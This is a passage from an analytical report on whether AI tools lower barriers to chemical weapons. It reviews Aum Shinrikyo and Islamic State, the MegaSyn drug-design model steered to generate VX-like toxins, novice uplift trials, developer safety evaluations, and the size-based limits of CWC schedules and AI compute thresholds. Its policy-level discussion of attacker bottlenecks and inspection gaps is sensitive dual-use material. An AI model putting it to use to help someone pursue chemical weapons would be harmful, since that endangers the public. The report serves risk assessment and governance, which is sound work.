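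Profit also gives drug makers a reason to keep trying. If a beginner had a 10% chance of success on each attempt (an invented figure), two attempts would give a 19% chance of at least one success, and 20 attempts would give an 88% chance. Learning would raise these odds, and drug makers learn because customers soon complain about a bad batch. Aum also improved through trial and error, but its accidents and leaks helped to expose it. A lone attacker who wants to strike once may never get enough practice.

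People who make drugs for money can also teach each other. An experienced producer can take on a helper who later leaves and starts another laboratory, which spreads tacit knowledge. Weapons makers have much less opportunity to teach each other. In Aum, most members didn't know what the weapons team was doing, so they couldn't learn from it or correct its mistakes.

Precursors probably matter at least as much. According to the newsletter, every industrialised country produces precursors for amphetamine-type stimulants, and they are easy to smuggle. Governments watch the precursors of nerve agents much more closely, and far fewer people have an ordinary reason to buy them.

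The same chemist in Aum made both drugs and nerve agents, and the cult had probably set up his laboratory originally to make drugs for its rituals. His case suggests that skill in one kind of illegal chemistry can carry over to the other. A fairly large number of people who make illegal drugs may therefore already have some of the skills and habits of secrecy that a weapons maker would need. Most of them presumably avoid making weapons because they want to make money, and mass murder would hurt their business.

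Weapon makers can have the same conditions that helped drug makers, but they seem to need something like a state to provide them. Islamic State had industrial chemicals, a team that could share what it learned, and years to practise. UNITAD found that the group even paid its forces for using chemical weapons. As a result, it carried out a series of attacks instead of one or two. A government that secretly helped a terrorist group could provide similar conditions. Danzig and colleagues regard such help as a special danger because governments have more workers and can bring in outside experts.

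I think the drug comparison is weak evidence for premise 2 in the case of a small group without a protector. But it does show that low skill need not be a permanent barrier. If skill spread among drug makers through repetition and teaching, then a tool that shortened the practice or replaced the teacher could matter even if it didn't make equipment cheaper.

### Why most attackers choose something simpler

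Premise 3 requires that some people who want to kill would choose a chemical. Even Islamic State, an army fighting on many fronts, did so only occasionally. Strack counted 76 of its chemical attacks over three years, or about two a month.

Strack describes how, by 2017, the group had also begun dropping small bombs from commercial drones, which forced Iraqi soldiers to stop and take cover much as a chemical attack did. Drones suited the group better because they were cheaper and easier to use, and they didn't depend on specialists whom the US-led coalition was hunting. So attackers can turn away from chemicals when another weapon becomes cheaper or easier to use.

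Supporters of jihadist groups in the West have mostly used knives and vehicles. Islamic State published guides that encouraged them to poison food, but Strack thinks the idea had little appeal because many of these attackers wanted to die as martyrs in a confrontation with the police. Someone who poisons food anonymously does not die that way. If he is right, making poisons easier to produce would not much change which weapons these attackers choose.

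Aum's choices were more mixed. In 1989 its members strangled a follower who wanted to leave, because they had already locked him up and a rope was enough. Later that year, before he had a lawyer murdered, Asahara asked about the most powerful poison, but the cult didn't have it, so the killers used other means. The leaders first wanted chemicals for assassinations. They kept using them although most attempts failed, and then turned to mass killing, which fitted Asahara's prophecies of a coming apocalypse. Groups that care least about ordinary effectiveness may be the most likely to persist with chemicals.

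This makes intent hard to forecast from past attacks. Aum did not recruit violent people or advertise violent aims, but it began as a yoga group and turned to murder about five years later. The known cases also leave out anyone who considered using a chemical and gave up before doing anything the police could notice. Premise 3 is clearly true of a few groups, but we can't tell from the record what share of violent people they make up, or whether that share would rise if chemicals became easier to make.

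### The attempts nobody has seen

Ash Jogalekar (2025) writes in *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion piece for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that there have been no publicly documented amateur attempts to produce sarin or any other nerve agent in the past two decades or so. He says law enforcement uncovered more than a dozen plots involving ricin, a poison from castor beans, in the same period. He attributes the difference to controls on precursors rather than to a lack of chemical knowledge.

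Aum doesn't contradict him, because its attacks took place 30 years before he wrote and its chemist was not an amateur. Islamic State is a harder case, because MENA Affairs quotes a 2021 report in which United Nations investigators said the group was "suspected" of having used nerve agents. But UNITAD's later factsheet lists no nerve agents among the substances the group developed, and a programme that had a captured university was hardly amateur.

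A less famous case comes closer to disproving Jogalekar's claim. Strack reports that in June 2013 Iraqi forces arrested five men from Islamic State's predecessor who had set up three makeshift laboratories, reportedly to produce chemical agents. He does not name the agents. If one of them was a nerve agent, and if five militants with improvised equipment count as amateurs, the claim is wrong as Jogalekar states it. Even then, no such attempt is known to have succeeded.

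Jogalekar's explanation is less certain than his count. Precursor controls would produce the pattern he describes, because people who want a poison would settle for one made from a plant, but a lack of skill would produce it too. He says ricin is easy to produce, so choosing it does not show that a person could have made anything harder. Telling the two explanations apart would require cases of trained chemists who tried and failed to get the precursors for a nerve agent. Such people might give up after one refused order, or the police might keep the case secret, and neither would leave a public record.

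The ricin plots show that a small number of people outside large organisations want to use poison. There were more than a dozen plots in over two decades, or about one every year or two, which is rare but not negligible. The plots also suggest that such people use whatever they can easily get. If they can't make nerve agents because they can't get the precursors, cheaper laboratory equipment alone would make little difference. Jogalekar expects AI to weaken that barrier as well as the knowledge barrier, but the historical record he relies on comes almost entirely from before people had such tools.

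## Whether AI tools widen access to chemical weapons

Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State had no chatbots, so their failures can't show whether one would have helped. Researchers have since studied what AI models can produce by themselves and, less often, what people can do with a model's help. The studies of people are more relevant to premise 2, which is about people who still lack something they need.

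### Compared with what

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success from using an AI tool, usually compared with using an ordinary internet connection. If a chatbot gives a novice a fact that is also on the first page of a web search, it provides no uplift, even if the fact is dangerous. Researchers can't fairly test the same person both ways, because the first attempt would affect the second, so they randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give the AI tool to only one.

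How much an AI tool appears to widen access can depend on the baseline it is compared with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of its new model, Beam, concludes that Beam adds an immaterial amount to biological weapons capability "relative to the open-weight baseline". That comparison is sensible for deciding whether to release Beam, since anyone refused access could use a comparable open model. But it doesn't measure how much AI has added since people had only search engines. If each new model is slightly better than the last open one, every developer can truthfully report no material uplift while the total uplift keeps growing.

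Tools that help novices increase the number of people who can cause harm, whereas tools that help experts mainly make already capable people more dangerous. Helping experts can still lead to more additional successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% for each of 10,000 novices and from 50% to 80% for each of 100 trained chemists. If everybody tried, the expected number of successes would rise by 10 among the novices and by 30 among the chemists, even though only the novices' chances doubled.

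Resources matter as well as skill. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* distinguishes between laypeople who can buy only what ordinary shops sell, committed small groups with some access to equipment, and states. It puts Aum among the small groups, although few such groups could spend $30 million on a factory, as Aum did. Software that invents new poisons would help different actors among these three than software that explains laboratory procedures.

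### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

The best-known warning about AI and chemical weapons began with a conference invitation. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, helps run a meeting every two years on science that might affect the weapons treaties. The organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to talk about how someone could misuse its technology. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the company's chief executive, Ekins, reproduces the opening of the resulting 2022 article, which he wrote with Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi. They admit that the company had never considered misuse before.

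The company's MegaSyn program invents molecules that might become medicines. Other models predict how each molecule would behave in the body, and a score based on these predictions steers the search. Normally a molecule gains points for acting on the intended target and loses points for predicted toxicity. For the conference, the team changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity earned points too.

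In less than six hours, MegaSyn generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included VX and many other known chemical warfare agents, which the team identified by checking structures in public databases. The program also produced many new molecules, which the company's models predicted would be more toxic than the known agents.

The team had not expected this, because the program's training data contained none of these nerve agents. But they had chosen to steer the search towards compounds like VX. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they had already used MegaSyn to look for medicines that act on the same target in the body, so finding VX mostly shows that the program works well at its usual task.

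Computing power was clearly not a barrier. The article says the program ran on an in-house server, and Scientific American says it ran on a 2015 Mac. Whether skill was a barrier is harder to judge, because MegaSyn resembles open-source software that anybody can download, but the people who redirected it had spent decades building such models.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. Their toxicity was only predicted, and a model can be badly wrong about structures unlike those it was trained on. A weapon also needs properties other than toxicity. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, gives what seems the fairest reading, which is that the study showed how easily someone can turn a drug-design program towards poisons, and that this is dangerous whether or not these particular molecules would work.

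The four authors addressed their warning mainly to other researchers who design drugs on computers and don't think of their software as dangerous. They called themselves naive. The results made Urbina and Ekins uneasy enough to stop before narrowing down the list. In his later slides, Ekins says somebody should weigh the benefits and risks of such work before it starts, and he asks whether the article should have been published. It brought him invitations from the White House and the OPCW and a call from the FBI, but people who want to poison others could also read the coverage. Kosal saw the same problem in official warnings about biological weapons.

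### From a predicted molecule to a poison

Critics replied that inventing a molecule had never been the difficult part of developing a chemical weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought new regulation could be premature until someone showed that the software made weapons easier to develop.

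Kosal makes a similar case in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*. She accepts that design tools may lower barriers for an extremely motivated actor, such as a sophisticated state programme. But somebody still has to make the compound and handle it safely, which takes expertise and materials. Making and handling known chemicals is difficult, and new ones are harder because nobody has studied how they behave.

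Attackers may not need new molecules. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) call the MegaSyn result a wake-up call but point out that methods for making the traditional agents are already known and partly published. Copying an established method is easier than working out how to make something new. Invernizzi co-wrote both this paper and the MegaSyn article, so this is close to a clarification from the original team.

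Rosenzweig (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons*, disagrees. He grants that synthesis is not trivial, but says that drug developers turn designs into real substances all the time, and sees no reason why doing the same for poisons would be less feasible. His argument is persuasive about what a drug company could do. But drug developers rely on trained chemists with equipment and suppliers, so it gives no reason to think that a novice could do the same.

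The 2022 study is therefore evidence that AI tools could help states and other expert organisations develop chemical weapons, but it provides hardly any evidence about novices. The most obvious beneficiary would be a government that already has a weapons programme and wants an agent its opponents don't know.

General-purpose language models could help novices more, because they explain things and answer follow-up questions. Alampara and colleagues cite work in which such models wrote routes to an explosive and a nerve agent. They think that the need for specialised equipment, regulated materials and tacit expertise limits the danger for now, but that the models are gradually overcoming these barriers. A written route alone would have added little for Aum's chemist, who found what he needed in a library. It is still unclear whether a model can also get a beginner through the practical work.

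### 153 novices in a biology laboratory

The best test so far of whether AI tools widen access to chemical weapons concerns biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people recruited around Boston who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours every weekday and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff gave the volunteers goals but no procedures, and let them try each task as often as they liked.

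The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety filters were off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what an ordinary customer would have received. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

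The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a laboratory virus.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells, among people who attended almost every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models did not measurably help people finish, but with only nine finishers in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

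After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anywhere from a moderate hindrance to a large help, but the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. AI users also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

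The model's direct estimate was that success on the core sequence became 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Small gains could multiply more than this over a long project: if three independent tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become almost three times as likely. For 10,000 novices with the trial's 6.6% success rate, the direct estimate would mean about 870 successes instead of 660, with a plausible range from roughly 450 to 1,550. This range is wide, but it makes a twentyfold increase in able actors very unlikely for these tasks and these models.

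The volunteers' habits help explain the modest result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how a healthy culture looks or how to hold an instrument. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often invented wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors a beginner was unlikely to notice. Heavier AI users were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and AI users came to think less of the help over the weeks.

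More than half the people without AI managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. But far fewer people completed the whole sequence than the experts had expected.

### What carries over to chemistry

Hong and colleagues gave their volunteers a stocked, working laboratory, so the trial measured uplift only among people who had already passed the barriers of money, equipment and materials. A novice who wants to make a nerve agent first has to get suppliers to sell to them, and the trial did not test whether AI would help with that.

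Growing cells, which involves following an established procedure, is probably the closest comparison for the practical work. Danzig and his colleagues thought chemistry depends less than biology on tacit knowledge, and someone copying a known chemical doesn't have to design anything. If so, the observed ratio for growing cells, 1.25, may be a better guide to chemistry than the result for the whole sequence. But the volunteers could fail safely and start again the next day. Someone working with a poison may not get another attempt, so advice that prevents one serious mistake could matter more than it did in Boston.

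The age of the models is a bigger problem. Most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out, and developers have released several stronger generations since. Hong and colleagues say their result does not estimate the worst case. Better models should make fewer errors like those that spoiled the DNA task, but they may help less where participants lacked manual skill or did not know what to ask.

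*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects for work done entirely on computers. It compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with an expert baseline. The 4.16 and 1.42 figures are not strictly comparable, because the first measures accuracy on problems and the second measures completion of laboratory tasks. Still, the difference suggests that models help novices much less in the laboratory than on a computer.

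Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Uplift could therefore rise even if the models do not improve, as users get more practice or developers make the tools easier to use.

Some researchers think the emphasis on practical skill is a mistake. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their main examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

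His case does show that a determined individual can teach himself difficult chemistry. But he did it before language models existed, so it is hard to use as evidence of uplift from AI. If such people can already succeed by reading, then more people are capable than optimists assume, and AI would add fewer new ones. It is also a single success, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up.

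This evidence suggests that mid-2025 models would have made a beginner with a stocked chemistry laboratory somewhat more likely to succeed, but probably not many times more likely. No comparable laboratory measurement seems to be public for late-2026 models.

### Chemical attacks planned on paper

The nearest chemical equivalent appears to be *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), in which about 530 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The researchers, from Amazon and a firm called Nemesys Insights, were testing a model before its release. The chemical part had 137 participants, all of whom had taken at least one college-level course in the subject but had not finished a chemistry degree. Each played a lone attacker who had $7,500 and wanted to cause at least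 100 casualties.

One group planned with a search engine and another with the model. Members of a third group used a search engine on the first day, then revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts scored each stage of the plans without knowing which plans had involved AI.

Gupta and colleagues set a strict test for material uplift. Expert scores had to rise by a statistically significant amount, and by at least a tenth of the scale, for both plans written from scratch and revised plans. The chemical plans did not meet this threshold, but the radiological plans did, so the test could detect uplift in at least one case. The team then retrained the model and updated its filters, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

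Raters judged the model's chemistry instruction to be at the level of an expert teacher or higher in 69% of ratings, the highest share of the four fields. Yet plans written with the model's help were not materially better than those written with a search engine. Either people could find most of what they needed online, or they failed to use the model's advice well. Both explanations fit what happened in the Boston laboratory.

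After people revised the chemical plans with the model, experts scored only the non-scientific parts higher, and the gain fell short of the threshold. Some of that gain may have come from the extra day's work, because nobody in the study revised a plan on the second day without the model.

The experts also estimated how likely the plans were to succeed. The more pessimistic panel gave the chemical plans written or revised with AI an average chance of about 11% of causing mass casualties. That is alarmingly high for amateurs with $7,500, but it doesn't measure uplift because it covers only plans that involved AI. It may also be too high. Before the Boston trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, and both groups did much worse. The experts' estimates in Gupta's study were never tested, because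 nobody carried out any of the plans.

### What the developers decided

AI developers have to decide whether to release a model before the evidence about its risks is complete, and several have chosen to err on the side of caution. In July 2025 OpenAI began applying its "High" capability rating for biology and chemistry as a precaution. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes a wider pattern in 2025 of developers adding safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. A precautionary rating means that a company couldn't rule out a danger, which is a much weaker claim than a finding that novices succeeded.

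OpenAI's rating also reveals little about chemical capability. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, an essay by osint4cbrne in a newsletter about tracking unconventional weapons, says the company treats biological and chemical capability as one category and uses biological tests as the indicator. A model could therefore receive the rating for its biological capability alone.

Anthropic distinguishes between known and novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card, a report on safety tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

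Uplift to well-resourced states mostly helps actors who are already capable. Aum was also well resourced, but its need for secrecy kept it from hiring a process engineer. A capable model running on the cult's own computers would have given it expert advice in secret. The cult might have learned why its factory kept failing, although Murai might not have listened. Expert-level advice could therefore make a few groups like Aum capable, and each would be much more dangerous than a typical novice.

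These judgements come from companies assessing their own products. The companies have a commercial reason to play down a danger that would delay a release, and perhaps a reason to make a model sound powerful. Outsiders can't easily check the judgements, because the versions without safeguards stay inside the company.

### Whether chemistry gets less testing

osint4cbrne complains that the field measures biological risk in detail and assumes chemistry is close enough. The essay presents this as something the OPCW acknowledged in March 2026, but the commentary it cites for the claim dates from November 2025, before the OPCW's report came out. The complaint has to stand on other evidence.

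Developers often test models with a set of multiple-choice questions called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) lists 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial with human participants for biology, but for chemistry it measures knowledge with the WMDP questions. It states that a high score on them does not demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons.

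Even as a test of knowledge, WMDP is hard to interpret. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and the expert baseline that osint4cbrne cites for chemistry is only 43.3%. Working chemists look up many of the facts that the test requires from memory. A model that outscores them recalls more of these facts, which matters less to a user who can search for them.

Other evidence counts against the complaint. Amazon also tested whether Nova 2.0 Lite could recognise hazardous chemicals from pictures of their structures and respond safely. Gupta's study used the same design for chemistry as for biology, with almost the same number of participants. The essay itself lists a chemical safety benchmark with more than 30,000 prompts. Models have plenty of chemistry questions to answer, but there seems to be no trial in which people do hands-on chemistry with and without a model.

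Developers had a good reason to start with biology, because an infectious agent can spread on its own and kill far more people than a chemical released in one place. But biological results can mislead about chemistry. They would understate chemical uplift if models are better at explaining established procedures than at the design work that so many of the Boston volunteers failed at, and overstate it if most people who want to make a chemical weapon cannot get the chemicals they need from a supplier and so never start the lab work.

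A chemical trial could replace the dangerous target with a harmless compound that demands similar skills, just as Hong and colleagues used a laboratory virus as a stand-in. But the organisers would have to supply the materials, so even a perfect result would not show how much AI weakens the barrier that Jogalekar considers most important, access to precursors.

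## Rules that use size as the test

Governments control weapons precursors partly through the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors mostly visit sites that handle chemicals in bulk. Laws on AI similarly single out models that took an enormous amount of computing to train. Both treat the size of an operation as a sign of danger, which made sense when only armies had nerve agents and only the richest companies had capable models. Cheaper tools make size a less reliable sign, so these rules are a good test of premise 4, the claim that existing controls would miss the newcomers.

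### A ban with no minimum

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, it bans any toxic chemical or precursor held for a prohibited purpose, whether or not the chemical is on a list. Medicine, industry and research are among the permitted purposes, but the treaty text published by NTI requires the "types and quantities" to fit the purpose.

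Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a few grams of poison kept for a murder are a chemical weapon, while a waterworks can lawfully store tonnes of chlorine. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb to poison people.

Member states must also outlaw chemical weapons for everyone under their jurisdiction, so a lone poisoner breaks the law however small the amount. Quantity does determine what governments have to report to the OPCW and which sites its inspectors visit.

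### A laboratory and a plant

The Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. A UK government guide (2016) describes them as roughly based on a chemical's commercial use and its relevance to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with little or no ordinary use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts.

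The rules for Schedule 1 are the strictest. The treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, lets a country hold at most 1 tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. The country must make most of them at a single small facility that inspectors monitor. Other facilities need government approval and may make up to 10 kilograms a year. Under these rules, a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes does not have to declare its work to the OPCW or admit inspectors.

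For other chemicals, governments declare sites above a set quantity, and inspectors may visit sites above a second, usually larger, quantity. The Schedule 2 figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. The figures for unlisted chemicals come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*. The Schedule 3 inspection threshold comes from *Thresholds*, by India's national authority (NACWC).

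| Type of chemical | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, specially marked toxic chemicals | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes (30 tonnes for some classes) | 200 tonnes |

A hospital laboratory that makes 50 grams a year of a Schedule 1 chemical for medical research may need a licence under its own country's laws, but it does not have to be included in any declaration to the OPCW, while a factory that makes 300 tonnes a year of an unlisted organic chemical does. Inspectors can visit the factory with 120 hours' notice and stay for up to 24 hours, mainly to check that it is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. The factory's product may be harmless, but according to the UK guide, such plants matter because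 their equipment is versatile.

This arrangement makes sense if the danger is a government building a stockpile for war. Even a hundred exempt laboratories would together make less than 10 kilograms a year, while one converted factory could supply an army.

It offers much less protection against a small group, mainly because governments declare only the sites they know about, and less because of the 100-gram limit. Aum Shinrikyo's laboratory first made sarin in amounts well under the limit, and its factory was meant to make tonnes. The Convention was not yet in force, but even if it had been, neither site would have appeared in a declaration, because the cult hid both. Police, neighbours and suppliers would have had the same chance of noticing the cult under any threshold.

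The Convention also allows a member state to request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, whatever quantities the site handles. Such an inspection could in principle cover a small hidden plant, but no state is known to have requested one. A government that already knew where a terrorist laboratory was would send the police rather than rely on an inspection.

### When a small reactor makes a lot

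At a country's single small facility for Schedule 1 chemicals, the treaty allows no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres and limits the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres to 500 litres. It also bars production lines set up for continuous operation, so its negotiators seem to have understood that equipment size can be misleading.

The last condition matters because a vessel's volume is a poor guide to how much a continuous process can make. A device that produces one gram per minute makes about half a tonne in a year, however small it is. The microreactors that worried Nguyen and Trapp run continuously, so the Convention already excludes them from the one place where a government may lawfully make the most dangerous chemicals in quantity.

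Inspectors can enforce that condition only at a facility they visit. A government that wanted to hide a weapons programme would put its small reactors somewhere else, as both men feared. Smaller equipment therefore makes the Convention's size-based rules less effective against states. It changes little for lone actors, because inspectors applying those rules were always unlikely to find them.

### Twenty-seven months to list a Novichok

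The schedules' second weakness is that somebody has to add each new chemical or family of chemicals. On 4 March 2018, attackers poisoned the former double agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. ChemistryViews reports that Britain identified the poison as A-234, one of the Novichok nerve agents, and blamed Russia. The schedules did not list any Novichok agents at the time.

Members of the Convention approved adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1 on 27 November 2019, almost 21 months after the attack. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, according to a note from the OPCW (2019), because the treaty requires a 180-day wait after the Director-General notifies members. Jogalekar uses the 27 months between the attack and the listing to show how slowly the lists change.

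The delay was far longer if measured from when the poison was invented. The Soviet Union had developed Novichok agents before the Convention took effect, as the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* notes, so they were missing from the schedules for the treaty's first 23 years. The members could have acted sooner, because the criteria for Schedule 1 in an OPCW handbook (2019) cover a chemical developed as a weapon, even if nobody has used it. But a proposal to list such a chemical has to name it in public, and governments may not want to reveal what they know about another country's secret weapons.

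Politics also slowed the process. Russia initially objected to the proposal from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States, and accepted it only after the others agreed to add chemicals that Russia had suggested. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, treats the agreement as an important act of cooperation at a time when members were accusing each other of breaking the treaty. The additions were the first change the members had made to the lists.

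Listing the new chemicals was easy in one respect, because it put no burden on Australian industry. Australia's safeguards office, ASNO, asked industry and government bodies whether anyone in the country made or used them, and its *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997* reports no past or current interest. Listing a chemical with thousands of legitimate buyers would meet much more opposition.

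Using any chemical to poison people was already prohibited before Novichok agents were listed. Listing added a duty to declare the chemicals and accept verification, as Costanzi Research explains. A government that denies having a nerve agent is unlikely to declare it, whether or not it is listed. The delay probably matters more to customs officers and suppliers, who need to know which names to look for.

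### Judging a chemical by its effect

AI could greatly widen the gap between the lists and the possible poisons. The OPCW working group on AI estimates that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons fall outside current controls and may be just as lethal. It also thinks planning software could reveal gaps in the schedules, and it wants the OPCW to use the same kinds of software to find them first.

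The lists currently describe chemicals by structure and chemical class. Jogalekar proposes going further with a "function first" approach, in which the authorities would also look at what a molecule does in the body. They might flag any compound that acts strongly enough on the enzyme that nerve agents block, or that a computer model predicts will be highly toxic.

An effect-based rule would cover a new nerve agent before anyone had named it. But many useful chemicals, including some insecticides and medicines for Alzheimer's disease, act on the same enzyme as nerve agents. The rule would have flagged MegaSyn's ordinary search for medicines as well as the experiment with poisons.

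Predictions are also a weak basis for legal duties. If an expert spent one hour checking each of MegaSyn's 40,000 molecules, the work would take more than 20 working years. Two prediction programs might disagree about the same molecule, but a company needs to know in advance whether it has to declare what it makes. A customs officer can look up a chemical's name on a list, but would need a laboratory or a trusted computer model to judge its effect.

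Publishing a list of untested molecules that experts expect to be deadly would help people looking for new poisons. A secret list would avoid that danger and would be useful to inspectors or intelligence agencies, but companies could not follow it because they could not read it.

Effect-based methods are probably better used to help experts decide which chemicals or families to consider for listing, while legal duties stay tied to published names and structures. This is close to what the OPCW group recommends. Experts would spot dangerous chemicals sooner, but governments would still have to agree to list them, which was the slow step with Novichok.

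A novice is more likely to copy a known poison than to invent one, so gaps in the lists matter mainly for states and other expert groups.

### How AI laws count

AI laws measure size by training compute. For a typical language model, developers can estimate it with a simple formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses to process each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the European Union's AI Act threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

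| Rule | Threshold | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers report to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, adopted 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks | Duties began in August 2025 |
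| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers publish information on safety and report serious incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |

A model above the European threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk. A developer can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a smaller model it judges equally capable. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. The California law adds a test of the developer's size, applying its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

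Neither law relies entirely on compute. The AI Act bans certain uses of AI regardless of the model's size, much as the Convention bans poisoning regardless of the amount used.

The executive order's lower threshold for biology resembled the schedules more closely than anything in the other two laws did, because its drafters picked out a subject they considered dangerous and set the threshold a thousand times lower for it. That threshold was still not very low, since AlphaFold, which took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, would have fallen a thousand times below it.

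### What a threshold is good for

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny. It correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, can be quantified, and can be checked by outsiders. Developers also often know it before training begins.

The main advantage of a size threshold over testing the finished model is that regulators can find out about the model while there is still time to prepare for it. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about a month on 10,000 modern chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A developer has to plan and pay for that in advance, and a cloud company that rents out the chips will notice a customer using so many.

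Thresholds also exempt small developers from the rules. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, defends thresholds as the best available way to reduce the burden of AI regulation. It responded to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had just vetoed an AI bill and questioned whether regulation should be based on computing cost rather than a system's actual risks. But a developer has to test a model to learn its actual risks, so a rule based on them would require at least some work from every developer. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has a compute threshold.

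The strongest reason to accept size thresholds is that they cover the largest models, where new capabilities usually appear first. Smaller developers and open models tend to catch up months or years later. A regulator who watches only the largest models may miss most of the people who later use a capability, but could still learn about it before they have access to it.

Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a first filter that triggers notification and testing, with decisions about safeguards based on the test results. Heim also co-wrote the 2023 paper on how efficiency spreads capabilities, so he almost certainly knows the problem that critics raise most often. He is also a co-author of *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service that considers compute as a measure for the AI Act.

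### How a number goes out of date

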